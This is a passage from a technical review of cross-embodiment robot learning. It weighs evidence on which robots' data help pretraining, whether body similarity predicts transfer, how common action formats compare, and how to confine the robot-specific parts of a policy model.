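The G1 and H1 recordings come from the same public dataset and cover the same number of task categories, 247. The G1 data helped, even though the G1's body differs substantially from TianGong's, but with the H1 data the robot could not finish the task. Bai and colleagues point out that the basket task requires moving arms and legs together, and that the G1 recordings contain more of this movement than the H1 and AgiBot recordings. The Leju recordings also contain a lot of it but did not help, perhaps because they cover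 only five task categories.

The sources also differed in size. The team's own data had about 4 million frames, AgiBot 3.8 million, the G1 and H1 together 3.4 million, and Leju 2.3 million. Size matters, since pretraining on 10% or 20% of the full mixture gave no successes, and pretraining on half of it gave six, fewer than with no pretraining. But size can't explain why AgiBot did worse than the smaller G1 collection, or why adding H1 recordings to the team's own data cut successes from 12 to zero.

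With 15 attempts, the drop from 12 to 7 after adding AgiBot data could be chance. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur about one time in eight. A drop from eight to zero is much harder to explain by chance, but it could still reflect the training settings as much as the robots, because this model was very sensitive to its settings. Doubling the weight of one part of the training loss, or extending the image history from two steps to eight, also cut success from 80% to zero. The H1 data might have done better with other settings or on another task.

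In XPENG Robotics' *Inside Fe0*, small amounts of data from other bodies also increased the error in predicted actions for unfamiliar movements, though larger amounts reduced it. The company combined a fixed three hours of pick-and-place data from its IRON humanoid with between 0% and 100% of a pool of human and robot data more than 1,500 times as long. Adding the full pool cut the average error by about 8%. Recognising objects and coping with new scenes improved most, and unfamiliar movements improved least.

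On the real robot, the model with the full pool could pick out objects it had never handled and push a door closed, but it failed at movements that must stay in one plane. The model with no pool failed at all of these tasks. Because the pool grew each time, the test can't separate the effects of variety and volume, but the result fits the finding of Yang and colleagues that varied data help a robot more with what it sees than with how it must move.

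### Does a similar body make a better source?

A team could use robot specifications to choose its data if robots with similar bodies were reliably better sources. *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026) tested whether they are, using 29 simulated robots: 14 arms, seven four-legged robots and eight humanoids or other two-legged robots. It described each robot by 13 numbers, including mass, payload and number of joints, and used these to measure how much two robots differ.

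Each of the 812 tests paired a source robot with a target robot. The experimenters trained a network on data from the source, froze its shared middle part, and trained new input and output parts on 30 demonstrations from the target. They compared the result with the same network trained only on those 30 demonstrations. The average gain was 0.8 percentage points, and only 5% of pairs gained more than 10 points. The distance between source and target had almost no correlation with the gain (0.04).

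*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* seems to show the opposite. Among its 16 walking robots, those with more similar bodies had better-aligned gradients, with a correlation of 0.63. However, the correlation is with gradient alignment, not success. The published gradient comparison also uses expert recordings, and shared training on those recordings made almost no difference to performance. Finally, the 120 pairs come from only 16 robots, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent observations.

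The two designs also share weights differently. The walking robots all trained one network at the same time, so their updates could conflict. In the 812 tests, a single source trained the shared part and the target never changed it, so their updates couldn't conflict there. Similarity could therefore matter when choosing robots to train together, even if it doesn't matter when choosing one source to start from.

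The preprint is also weaker evidence against similarity as a predictor than the number of pairs suggests. Success on a given target varied no more between sources than chance would produce, so no measure of the robots could have predicted the differences. With thirty demonstrations, the targets may have had little to gain from other robots' data. In a smaller test with three arms and only five target demonstrations, sources with a different body gave a gain of 5.4 points, and sources with the same body gave 12.1. The experiment could evidently detect transfer, although the same-body data also included the target's exact task.

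One check in the preprint, which would be useful in other studies, was whether a simple category predicts the gain from pretraining as well as detailed body features do. When a model pretrained on 28 robots adapted to the remaining one, the 13 body features predicted the gain well, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but whether the robot was an arm predicted it better, at 0.83. Among the 14 arms, the features had no reliable predictive value. The walking-robot correlation could similarly reflect leg count, since it includes pairs with different numbers of legs. The grouping experiment on the same robots is some evidence against this, because groups based on detailed body structure worked much better than groups based mainly on leg count.

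In *Dynamic Soft Embodiment Grouping for Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning*, another study of 16 simulated robots, Fakhari Zavareh, Ma and colleagues (2026) grouped the robots using both body similarity and current gradients. Letting a robot contribute to several groups then worked better than assigning it to one, but assigning it to one worked better when they used gradients alone. So even where similarity is useful, it is not obvious how best to use it.

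Similarity to the target robot probably matters more when that robot supplies no data. In *CrossBFM* (2026), an encoder trained on two humanoids had to infer a code for the behaviour of a third. The match with the correct code was 0.59 to 0.63 when the new robot had a close relative in training, but 0.25 for the Booster T1, which had none. According to the paper, a poor match doesn't always produce wrong behaviour. When Spraggett left one of seven humanoids at a time out of the training set, the smaller robots did worse if the missing robot was close to their size and better if it was one of the tallest.

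Comparing whole bodies may also miss what a task needs. *RichMap* (2026) used policies from an xArm6 to push blocks with three Universal Robots arms of different sizes. The policies succeeded more often on arms whose reach across the workspace was more similar to the xArm6's, and the main differences were in a small region near the base. Data from one arm could therefore help another with a very different mass if both can reach the places where the work happens.

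### More robots or more data from one?

*Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* also tested this choice directly by dividing a fixed number of source episodes among one, three or six robots, then adapting the model to a robot outside that set.

| Total source episodes | All from one robot | Split among six robots |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43.6% | 42.6% |
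| 60 | 51.0% | 48.6% |
| 120 | 52.1% | 45.9% |

The preprint concludes that concentrating the data on fewer robots is better, but all three confidence intervals include zero. A safer reading is that spreading so few episodes over more robots brought no visible benefit. When each new source robot came with its own episodes, so that the total grew, success on an unseen Franka Panda rose from 57% to 94%. The fixed-budget test suggests that this rise may be due more to the extra episodes than to the variety of robots.

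A team that will use one known robot should probably start by recording on that robot. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this helped more than the same effort spent collecting data from other robots. Kareer and colleagues found the same when they compared human and ARX recordings. If all the recordings come from one room or a few tasks, varying the scenes and tasks is likely to help more than buying a second kind of robot.

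Using data from another robot makes more sense if that robot is much cheaper to operate or already has a large dataset. Some of the new budget should then go to paired demonstrations. For example, a team with a new Franka and years of WidowX recordings could record both robots doing the same tasks with the same objects.

As a collection grows, adding data from another robot may become more useful than adding more from the first. In the GO-1 experiments, going from 100,000 to 250,000 demonstrations raised the score by 0.06, but the next 750,000 raised it by only 0.05. Nobody has compared the two options at this scale with data of equal quality, and the preprint's largest budget was 120 episodes.

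Before adding a source, a team can test it by pretraining with and without it and comparing the results on the target robot. A full pretraining run for *HEX* took about 1,000 GPU-hours, which is affordable compared with months of recording. Body similarity can help a team choose which sources to try, but the G1 and H1 results show that testing is still necessary.

A team that doesn't yet know which robots it will support can't concentrate its budget on data for a particular robot. It needs data from varied robot bodies, which is probably cheaper to generate in simulation than to collect on real robots.

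## Can a common action format remove the differences between robots?

A common action format is meant to make the same numbers describe the same action on every robot. A format that leaves out more detail about the robot's body lets more robots share data, but the target robot then needs more software, calibration or data of its own to turn the model's output into motor commands. The table shows this tradeoff for moving a mug 5 cm to the right.

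| Format | What the model outputs | What the target robot still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | An angle for every joint | Only its usual low-level controller |
| End-effector motion | A path for the gripper, relative to the base or to the gripper's starting pose | Software that finds joint angles |
| Fingertip pose in the camera's frame | A path for the fingertips, as seen from the camera | The same software, and the camera's position and orientation |
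| Latent action | A learned code for the change between two images | A decoder trained on its own data |
| Desired object motion | A path for points on the mug | A grasp, a prediction of how the mug will respond, and a method for finding the arm's motion |

### Joint commands

Developers can give each kind of quantity a fixed place in the list of actions, instead of padding a list of joint angles with zeros. The VLA in Alibaba's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) uses a list of 80 numbers. Each of two arms has seven places for joint angles, nine for the end effector's pose, one for a gripper and 12 for the joints of a hand, and the other 22 are for extras such as a mobile base. A robot fills only the places it has, and the training loss ignores the rest. This keeps a gripper's opening out of the place where another robot has an elbow angle. But the third joint of a UR5e still does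 a different job from the third joint of a Franka, and the Qwen team found that even two datasets from the same robot model can use different conventions for joint angles.

Joint commands have the advantage of specifying the robot's whole posture. An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper still while its elbow swings through a range of positions, and only a joint-level command determines which position the elbow takes. *Pixel-UMI* (2026), which teaches robots whole-body manipulation from human demonstrations, compared joint targets with target poses for the head and both end effectors. It chose absolute joint targets, even though target poses would have been easier to share between robots.

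### End-effector motion

Forward kinematics computes an end-effector pose from the joint angles by multiplying one transform per joint. The target robot has to do the reverse, called inverse kinematics, and find joint angles that produce the pose. Where several solutions exist, the robot's own software picks one, so the model can't make the arm keep its elbow away from a shelf or push a drawer shut with its forearm.

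A pose also depends on the robot's base frame, but a relative pose need not. Let T₀ be the gripper's pose at the start of a chunk and T_k its pose k steps later. If an engineer redefines the base frame, both are multiplied by the same transform B, and

(B T₀)⁻¹ (B T_k) = T₀⁻¹ T_k

so B drops out. *PrimeSim* measures every pose in a window from the first frame for this reason, among others. The result is a motion along the hand's own axes, which manufacturers define differently. On one gripper the z-axis may point along the fingers, and on another the x-axis may.

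The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* groups end-effector formats by whether they use the frame of the robot, the camera or the wrist. It recommends specifying the same details for all three: the frame's origin, axes and handedness, the reference point on the tool, whether commands are absolute or relative, the rotation format, and the units.

A model can learn to control a robot's posture and still share training data across different bodies. *Nexus-VLA* (2026) trains one model on both joint commands and wrist or end-effector motion. Robot recordings supply both, but human recordings supply only wrist motion, so a mask leaves the missing values out of the loss.

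### Fingertip poses in the camera's frame

Xie and colleagues argue that the camera offers a better common frame than the base, because the model sees the scene from there anyway. Their format gives the pose of the closed fingertips relative to the camera, as a product of four transforms:

T(fingertip → camera) = T(base → camera) · T(flange → base) · T(fingertip → flange) · S

The product is easiest to follow from right to left:

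1. S redefines the gripper's axes so that z points along the fingers and y points in the direction in which they close.
2. The next transform moves the reference point from the flange to the fingertips, using a model of the gripper's geometry.
3. Forward kinematics places the flange relative to the robot's base.
4. The camera's measured position and orientation convert the result from the base frame to the camera's frame.

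Two robots with different recorded flange positions can have the same fingertip position in the camera's frame. Suppose a camera looks straight back at a robot from 120 cm in front of its base. The flange is 60 cm from the base and the fingertips are 15 cm further on, so they are 45 cm from the camera. A second robot has its camera 140 cm in front of its base, its flange 75 cm from the base, and a 20 cm gripper, so its fingertips are also 45 cm from the camera. For a robot with two arms, the shared camera frame also shows where the arms are relative to each other.

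The fourth step is the hard one because most datasets don't record where the camera was. Xie and colleagues wrote software that estimates this from old recordings. It tracks a point on the gripper through the video, computes the gripper's path in space from the recorded joint angles, and finds the camera pose from which that path would look like the tracked one. It then draws the robot's outline as seen from this pose and adjusts the pose until the drawing matches the image. On a set of real Franka images, the average error was 7.1 cm after the first stage and 0.8 cm after the second.

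The method was less reliable on messier data. Tracking failed in five of 20 DROID scenes, and 14 of the other 15 produced a usable camera pose. These 14 poses differed from DROID's own calibration by an average of 4.4 cm and 3.9 degrees, though some of that difference comes from errors in DROID's recorded poses, which are sometimes visibly wrong. Converting 16 datasets from four kinds of robot, about 97,000 episodes in all, required people to select clips in which the gripper stayed in view and to intervene when the tracking or the outlines failed.

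### Five ways to pretrain

Xie and colleagues then compared five ways of preparing a model for RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. One version had no pretraining on robot data. The other four were pretrained on recordings from the 16 datasets but handled the actions differently: raw mixing with padding, raw mixing with the robot named in the prompt, a separate input and output layer ("head") for each dataset, and camera-frame actions. The team then fine-tuned all five on the same 2,500 simulated demonstrations, testing each at six points along the way. The last column is the mean of the six published scores.

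| Pretraining | Best score | After 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 12.8% | 42.4% | 29.3% |
| Raw mixing | 37.7% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 31.1% |
| Robot named in the prompt | 39.4% | 23.7% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| Separate heads | 36.8% | 19.1% | 33.0% | 28.6% |
| Camera-frame actions | 48.0% | 24.7% | 48.0% | 36.8% |

Three of the four kinds of pretraining did harm, judging by the best scores, and Xie and colleagues conclude that mixing raw actions can cause negative transfer. That conclusion depends heavily on the last test. Raw mixing scored higher than no pretraining in all five earlier tests, though in one case by only 0.3 points. The scores also vary a lot between tests. The camera-frame model fell from 42.8% to 29.7% between two tests and then rose to 48.0%. The camera-frame model's lead is more convincing than the harm from raw mixing,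 because it came first in five of the six tests.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the lead is due to using the camera's frame. The new format also standardised the gripper's axes and moved the reference point to the fingertips, and no version made those two changes while keeping the base frame.

On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, the team tested four policies on four tasks, with 80 attempts each. Half of the attempts used new objects, positions or backgrounds, or a longer task.

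| Policy | All attempts | Changed conditions only |
|---|---|---|
| No robot pretraining | 35.0% | 22.5% |
| Raw mixing | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Camera-frame actions | 77.5% | 72.5% |

On the real robot, raw mixing beat no pretraining by 16 points, although it had hurt performance in simulation. It probably helped here because the real robot had only a few demonstrations to learn from, which left more for pretraining to add, and because its camera images looked more like the pretraining data than simulated images do. The pretraining data also included about 15,000 recordings from ALOHA robots, the same kind as the one tested, so some of the gain may come from those recordings rather than from other kinds of robots.

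The lead over π0.5 is six successes in 80, which could easily be chance. π0.5 did better on towel folding, with 16 successes in 20 against 11. Camera-frame actions beat raw mixing by a much larger margin, 62 successes to 41, and this is the comparison relevant to the action format.

### Camera-frame actions with more data

The Qwen team used the camera's frame for a much larger collection of 38,100 hours, about two thirds of it synthetic video in which software had replaced human arms with robot arms. Their model outputs a movement along the camera's axes instead of an absolute pose, which makes it less sensitive to calibration errors. If the camera's measured orientation is four degrees off, a 5 cm movement ends about 0.35 cm from where it should, whereas an absolute target 80 cm from the camera could be off by 5.6 cm.

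They also considered a more compact formula that describes the motion as a single rigid transform of the camera's space. It gives identical numbers for the flange and the fingertip, so nobody has to agree on a reference point, but it mixes rotation into translation. If the gripper turns by 10 degrees on the spot, 80 cm from the camera, the translation part can be as large as 14 cm even though the fingertips haven't moved. The team rejected the formula because such values are widely spread and magnify calibration errors.

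To test the format on new arms, the researchers fine-tuned the model on simulated demonstrations from one AgileX robot and ran it on three others, with the cameras and the grippers' starting poses matched.

| Commands | ARX-X5 | UR5 | Franka | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 37.6% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 14.5% |
| End-effector, in the camera's frame | 42.9% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 23.9% |

The ARX-X5 has six joints and a reach similar to the AgileX arm's, and joint commands transferred to it nearly as well as camera-frame commands. Camera-frame commands did much better on the UR5. They also helped on the Franka, but a 5.9% success rate is still close to complete failure, and the action format can't change the arm's appearance or reach. When the robot stayed the same, joint commands did slightly better than camera-frame commands in the hardest conditions (62.6% against 60.8%), so the camera-frame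 format helps only when the robot changes.

A test on real ARX arms gave stronger evidence that the format helps. The team trained one policy on 6,000 demonstrations from another two-armed robot and 130 from the ARX arms, then tested the ARX arms on four tasks that resembled only those in the other robot's data. The full model succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts. A version that kept the fixed places for joints and grippers but not the camera's frame succeeded in five, and a version with neither succeeded in three.

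Expressing actions in the camera's frame requires calibrated cameras for both the training data and the target robot. Where calibration is missing, a flag switches the Qwen model to movements relative to the robot's base. *JoyAI-RA 0.1* (2026), another robot foundation model, also uses the camera's frame only where its developers trust the recorded camera pose. A common format therefore often covers only part of a data collection.

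### Latent actions

The formats so far all rely on an engineer to say which quantities correspond. A latent action model tries to learn this from video, which needs no action labels at all. Two networks train together:

1. An inverse model receives an image o_t and a later image o_{t+H}, and compresses the change between them into a short code z.
2. A forward model receives o_t and z, and predicts the later image or a compact description of it.

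The forward model never sees the later image, so the code z has to carry the information about what changed, and z is too small to hold a copy of the whole picture. The trained inverse model then labels every recording with codes. A policy learns to predict the codes from images and instructions, and a small decoder for each robot, trained on that robot's own recordings, turns them into joint commands.

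Nothing in this procedure forces two robots to share codes. The largest change between two images may be a moving shadow, and the same motion by two different arms changes different pixels. Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, tested a remedy. For any two clips i and j in a batch, they compute how similar the recorded motions are, S^a_ij, and how similar the codes are, S^z_ij, then add the squared difference to the loss:

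L = L_prediction + λ Σ (S^z_ij − S^a_ij)²

Both similarities are cosines, so two motions in the same direction score 1 and two in opposite directions score −1. The inverse model only has to give similar codes to similar motions, not predict the commands.

The test used two simulated robots, a two-armed Aloha and a pair of Franka arms. The training data had 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks per robot. After training on both robots' data together, each robot attempted its own three tasks and the three that had been demonstrated only on the other robot.

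| What the policy predicts | Own tasks | Other robot's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | 53.7% | 24.0% |
| End-effector motion | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Latent actions, from video alone | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| Latent actions that must also predict the recorded commands | 65.7% | 34.0% |
| Latent actions matched to the similarity of joint motions | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| Latent actions matched to the similarity of end-effector motions | 70.3% | 53.0% |
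| The same, with clips compared across robots | 69.3% | 61.3% |

Averaged over the two robots, predicting the commands slightly raised success on a robot's own tasks but not on the other robot's tasks, presumably because it adds robot-specific detail to the code. End-effector motion worked poorly as the policy's output but very well for measuring which motions are alike.

Learning the format from video isn't enough by itself. With another common design for the two networks, unsupervised latent actions reached only 27.0% on the other robot's tasks. An earlier system called villa-X reached 22.3%, slightly below plain joint commands. Adding wrist cameras to the best version lowered its score from 61.3% to 46.0%. Differences of a few points mean little here, since the version with a tenth of the similarity labels scored 65.7%, higher than the version with all of them.

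Each target robot needs its own decoder, and training one takes a fair amount of data. The system kept its full performance when the decoder was trained on all 150 demonstrations per robot and the similarity loss used only 15. When the decoder was also limited to 15, success on the other robot's tasks fell to 31.0%.

A robot new to the system did far worse. Alvarez and colleagues recorded 300 demonstrations on a pair of UR5 arms and trained a decoder for them, leaving everything else unchanged. When they converted recorded UR5 motions into codes and back, the arms could still complete some tasks, so the codes did describe the new robot's motion. But when the policy chose the codes, it failed in all 300 attempts. The policy had not been trained on images of a UR5, and a shared action code doesn't help much if the policy can no longer interpret the images it receives.

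A code learned from images also leaves out whatever the images don't show, such as how hard the robot presses on a table.

### Desired object motion

The last format leaves out the robot and specifies only how the object should move. *Dream2Flow* (Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extracts this motion from a generated video. Given a photo of the scene without the robot and an instruction such as "open the oven", a video generator shows a person doing the task. Other software then finds the object, tracks points on it through the video and estimates their depth. This gives each point a 3D path in the robot's coordinate frame.

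The robot then has to find commands u that make the real points x follow the desired points P:

minimise Σ_t ( Σ_i ‖x_i,t − P_i,t‖² + cost of the robot's motion )

This requires a model of how the object will respond to the robot. On the real arm, Dharmarajan and colleagues assume that the gripped part moves rigidly with the gripper. Another program proposes grasps, and the system picks the one nearest to the thumb of the hand in the generated video, so the grasp still reflects a human's choice of where to hold the object. For pushing a block in simulation, the researchers train a network to predict the effect of each push.

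The path the gripper must follow depends on where it holds the object. To open an oven door by 60 degrees, a gripper 30 cm from the hinge travels along a 31 cm arc, while one 15 cm from the hinge travels half as far. *UMR* (2026) includes the conversion from object motion to gripper motion in its format. If W is the object's motion in the room and G is the gripper's pose when it grasps the object, the motion in the gripper's own frame is G⁻¹WG, as long as the object doesn't slip. Other systems pass the object's path to a trained policy or a controller. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) adds contact points and the object's final state to the path, which suggests that the path alone doesn't specify enough.

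Specifying how an object should move lets robots with different bodies use different strategies. Dharmarajan and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for making a door follow the desired path. A fixed arm with a gripper, a four-legged robot with an arm and a humanoid with hands each learned its own way to open the door. But each robot learned separately by trial and error, so they shared little beyond the goal.

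Errors can also enter before the robot moves. In 60 real attempts, 12 failures came from the generated video, four from the tracking and four from the robot's execution. Objects in the video sometimes changed shape or appeared from nowhere. Like latent actions, the format does not represent force. It also suits only tasks in which something visibly moves.

### Shared descriptions next to the actions

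A model can also keep its robot's ordinary commands while learning to predict descriptions that more robots share. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (July 2026) tested three: boxes around the relevant objects, phrases such as "move left and down", and traces of the path the gripper is about to follow in the image. The main tests were in simulation and used only a little data from each target robot.

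Each description improved transfer on average, and traces helped most. On three of the four tasks, the benefit of predicting all three descriptions grew with the amount of data from other robots. Predicting them raised success by 5% with target data alone, 15% with 900 demonstrations per task from other robots, and 19% with 3,000. The trend reversed on the fourth task, turning on a tap, probably because taps vary so little that target data were nearly enough.

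All the simulated robots in this study already used the same end-effector commands and the same controller. The common format evidently hadn't removed all the differences between them, or the descriptions would have helped less. A model whose pretraining data contained boxes and traces but no actions still did 11% better than one pretrained on the actions without descriptions.

The descriptions seem to work by changing what the model learns, since it did about as well when it skipped them during use and predicted the action directly. They helped less on a Panda arm with a gripper that none of the source robots had. On that arm, traces alone beat the combination, pretraining without actions did not help, and performance stayed well below that of a model pretrained on the same robot.

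With pretraining only in simulation, the descriptions improved task progress on two real arms by 28%. Without them, adding simulated data from other robots improved on the target demonstrations alone by only 7%. This test was more demanding because the real arms had different controllers and command rates from the simulated ones, but it involved only 10 to 30 attempts per task and robot. The simulated cameras, scenes and tasks were also the same for every robot, which made the traces easier to share than traces collected by many laboratories would be.

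### Designed or learned?

Ai, Christensen and Su object to hand-designed action formats in general. An end-effector format assumes that only the gripper's motion matters, which fails when a task needs the whole body or a particular dynamic response. A contact-based format assumes that the target robot can make the same contacts. A robot that can't may need another strategy, which the format may be unable to express. They expect these limitations to matter more as data and computing power grow, as happened in computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones, and in chess programs, where self-play reduced the need for them. They would rather have models learn the correspondences between robots, possibly as latent actions that link different motor commands with similar effects.

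The objection is valid for what a format leaves out, and the choice of joint targets in *Pixel-UMI* is a practical example, but the objection applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. An end-effector format can describe both shaking a garment open and unfolding it slowly. If a slow arm tries to shake the garment, it does so because it was trained on examples of shaking, and a learned format would have the same problem. The format causes the problem only when the better strategy uses something the format omits, such as an elbow, a leaning torso or a controlled force. Developers can add some of this back, as OmniAct does by predicting a change for every joint along with the end effector's motion.

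Defenders of designed formats usually reply that these formats already work with little data, and Ai, Christensen and Su concede the immediate gains. For example, in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model with no robot training. They drew the gripper's axes on the wrist-camera image and gave the model the distance to the nearest surface ahead. The model responded in text with a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation and a gripper opening, and ordinary geometry converted these into joint angles.

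On six simple tasks with a UR3 arm, such as picking up a block or closing a laptop, the untrained model succeeded in 79.4% of attempts. Four VLAs needed roughly 30 or more demonstrations per task to match that, and with 50 they reached 86% to 97%. But when the researchers varied the objects' positions, poses and colours, the VLAs fell to between 26% and 40%, while the untrained model stayed at 77.3%. Its success fell to zero when either the drawn axes or the distance was removed, so it depended on the designed interface. It also had to reason at length before each action, and without that reasoning it succeeded in only 11.7% of attempts.

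It generally failed at harder tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or hanging a cup on a peg, until Yi and colleagues fine-tuned it on UR3 demonstrations. The fine-tuned model then scored 63.9% on the UR3 and 62.2% on a seven-jointed Flexiv arm it had no data from. This is excellent transfer, but the setup favoured it, because the model used only the wrist camera, which probably sees little of the arm behind it.

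The two approaches also overlap. In experiments by Alvarez and colleagues, latent actions improved most when the researchers used a designed measure, the similarity of end-effector motions, to identify which actions belong together. They expect that simpler methods would catch up with theirs given enough data, but that this would take a lot of computation.

Designed formats have so far shown little sign of reaching a ceiling. The Qwen team pretrained on between 1% and 100% of its data and measured the error in predicted actions on 154 unfamiliar tasks. The error fell steadily up to the full amount of data when each quantity had a fixed place in the format, whether or not the format used the camera's frame. With raw padded actions, the error in end-effector motion was much higher and fell erratically. However, the experiment did not include a learned format, and most of the data showed arms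 working at a table, where the gripper's motion is usually what matters. The fairest test of the objection would train models with designed and learned formats on the same growing collection of data and include tasks that need an elbow, a torso or a set amount of force. If Ai, Christensen and Su are right, the designed format should stop improving first on those tasks.

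## Can the robot-specific part be confined to a small component?

Developers can leave each robot's sensor readings and commands as they are, rather than impose a single action format, and add a component that translates them. All the robots share the rest of the network. The component can contain well under a thousandth of the model's parameters. But a small component doesn't necessarily mean the robots share much, because a large network can hold separate rules for each robot and use the component only to choose among them.

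### Robot-specific inputs and outputs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers*, divided a model called HPT into three parts:

1. A "stem" for each robot receives its camera images and its joint or gripper readings. It converts each kind of input, whatever its length, into 16 vectors of a fixed size.
2. A "trunk", which all the robots share, processes these vectors and combines the result into one vector.
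3. A "head" for the particular robot and task converts that vector into a sequence of commands.

Each training step updates the trunk and only those stems and heads whose data are in the batch. To add a robot, developers freeze the trunk and train a new stem and head from scratch. Wang and colleagues pretrained on up to 52 datasets and report that this improved fine-tuned policies by over 20% on new tasks. The datasets included simulations and human video as well as data from many robots, so the variety of bodies may explain only part of the gain.

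Giving each robot a separate head limits how much motor skill can carry over between robots. Suppose only robot B has demonstrated opening a drawer, and the shared trunk represents this action with a number z that is always zero in robot A's recordings. In A's head, the gradient for the weight on z is proportional to z, so training never changes that weight. When A later faces a drawer, its head multiplies z by a weight that still has its random initial value. Even if the trunk represents the right action, A's head can't turn it into a suitable command. The effect is weaker in real networks because one feature usually serves many tasks.

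The preprint that tested 812 pairs of simulated robots used a similar design and found almost no average gain, although each shared part had been trained on only one robot.

Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*, used fewer separate parts. Their model, CrossFormer, trained on 900,000 trajectories from 20 robots and has one head for each type of robot:

| Head | Numbers in a command | Commands predicted at once |
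|---|---|---|
| Single arm | 7 | 4 |
| Navigation | 2 | 4 |
| Two arms | 14 | 100 |
| Four legs | 12 | 1 |

Each head is one linear layer that takes a vector of 512 numbers. Together, the four heads have about 18,000 of the model's 130 million parameters. All single arms use the same head, which outputs relative gripper movements, so a movement learned on a WidowX could in principle carry over to a Franka. A robot that fits one of the four types needs no new head. For example, CrossFormer could fly a small drone because a drone can follow the same two-number waypoints as a robot on wheels.

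In real-world tests, CrossFormer matched the same network trained only on the target robot's data. Doshi and colleagues conclude that their design avoids negative transfer, but the other robots' data did not clearly improve performance either.

*X-DiffVLA* (2026) notes that existing VLAs typically need a newly fine-tuned output head when the robot's morphology changes. It proposes one head for several kinds of end effector.

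### Are separate parts necessary?

*Qwen-VLA* compared three ways of connecting different action spaces to one network. The first gives each robot its own small input and output networks. The next joins all the robots' commands into one long list, where each robot has its own section. The simplest pads shorter commands with zeros and uses the same layers for every robot. The test used two simulated robots, a WidowX arm and a GR-1 humanoid:

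| Training | WidowX | GR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot separately | 62.8% | 53.4% |
| Jointly, with separate networks | 63.3% | 52.1% |
| Jointly, with separate sections | 63.0% | 52.8% |
| Jointly, with zero-padding | 63.0% | 53.2% |

Joint training changed success by between −1.3 and +0.5 points, which is small enough to be chance. The choice of connection also made almost no difference. Separate heads had the lowest average in the comparison by Xie and colleagues, so there is little evidence that they help. But this is a weak test of interference, because it used only two robots, and a WidowX and a humanoid are easy to tell apart in an image. The result shows that these two can share a network without harm, but it doesn't show that either learned from the other.

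The developers chose zero-padding, so the final model has no weights reserved for a particular robot. They also left out joint readings, which had improved success on a two-armed benchmark by at most 1.3 points. The gain was presumably small because the cameras already show the arms. The only robot-specific part is a text prompt that gives the robot's name, its number of arms, whether it has a waist or a mobile base, the command rate and the number of commands to predict.

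Each dataset keeps its own action format, so the shared weights have to learn every format. The Franka data include both relative end-effector commands and absolute joint commands, but the prompt template has no separate field for the format. The two presumably have to be distinguished by the robot's name or the command rate. Of the 1.15 billion parameters in the part that produces actions, only 4.9 million convert between commands and the network's internal vectors. Most of the robot-specific information is therefore stored in the shared weights.

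One experiment suggests that some motor skill carries over between arms. Before showing the model any images, the developers trained its action part to produce movements from the instruction and the robot prompt alone. The simulated data for this stage came from six kinds of arm, none of them a WidowX. After the same fine-tuning, success on the WidowX was 60.9% without this stage and 64.1% with it. The stage contained no images, so better perception can't explain the difference. A mixture of 80% real and 20% simulated motion raised success to 71.1%, but real motion alone lowered it to 51.0%. Because the results are so uneven and come from a single benchmark, the three-point gain is only weak evidence that motor skill carries over.

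### A learned label for each robot

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *X-VLA*, replaced the text prompt with numbers that the model learns. Each data source k has its own set of vectors e_k, which researchers call a soft prompt, and the model computes

a = f_θ(o, ℓ, e_k)

from the observation o and the instruction ℓ. Every recording updates the shared weights θ, but only recordings from source k update e_k. A prompt of 32 vectors with 1,024 numbers each, for example, would add about 33,000 parameters to the 0.9 billion in the released model, *X-VLA 0.9B (Libero Edition)*.

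A prompt for each data source can capture more than the robot's model name. Two Franka arms that respond differently to the same commands, like those Lee and colleagues tested, could have different prompts if their recordings were in separate datasets. But the prompt can also capture other differences between datasets, such as camera positions or the operators' speed.

A learned label is no use for a robot that wasn't in the training data. In the earlier example of two robots whose bases face opposite ways, the labels could become the required moves along x, e_A = 5 and e_B = −5. Now suppose robot C's base is turned by 53 degrees, so it has to move +3 cm along x (as well as 4 cm along y). Its label e_C should be 3, but a developer couldn't work that out from the labels for A and B. One demonstration from C would be enough to find it. In a real model, training only a new prompt can work if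 some setting of the prompt already makes the shared weights produce the right behaviour. A developer without demonstrations could try the prompts of similar robots, but this would be guesswork.

A description can help because its numbers mean the same thing for every robot. The correct x-movement in the example is 5 cos φ, where φ is the angle of the base. A model that receives φ and has trained on enough different angles could work out the 3 cm before C has moved. OmniAct's graph of joints is a much more complete description of this kind. But with only three training humanoids, a description made H-Zero's policy worse, since the model could use it as just another label.

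A robot's name, even when written in words, is closer to a label than to a description of its body. According to *Qwen-VLA*, developers can move the model to a physical robot by changing only the prompt, but its real-world tests used ALOHA arms, and its pretraining data included Mobile ALOHA. A name absent from the robot training data would help only if the underlying vision-language model had already linked it to the right kind of body.

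### Inferring the body from recent motion

The robot's own movements can supply some of the same information without anyone measuring the robot. Hwang and colleagues used test motions to estimate how a robot responds to commands, and the adapter in *SPACE* estimates the same thing. If the response is roughly linear, a few movements are enough. Each one gives three equations for the nine entries of the 3 × 3 matrix that describes the response, so three movements in different directions determine the matrix, and further movements average out the noise. This method could reveal the 53-degree turn of Robot C's base, for example.

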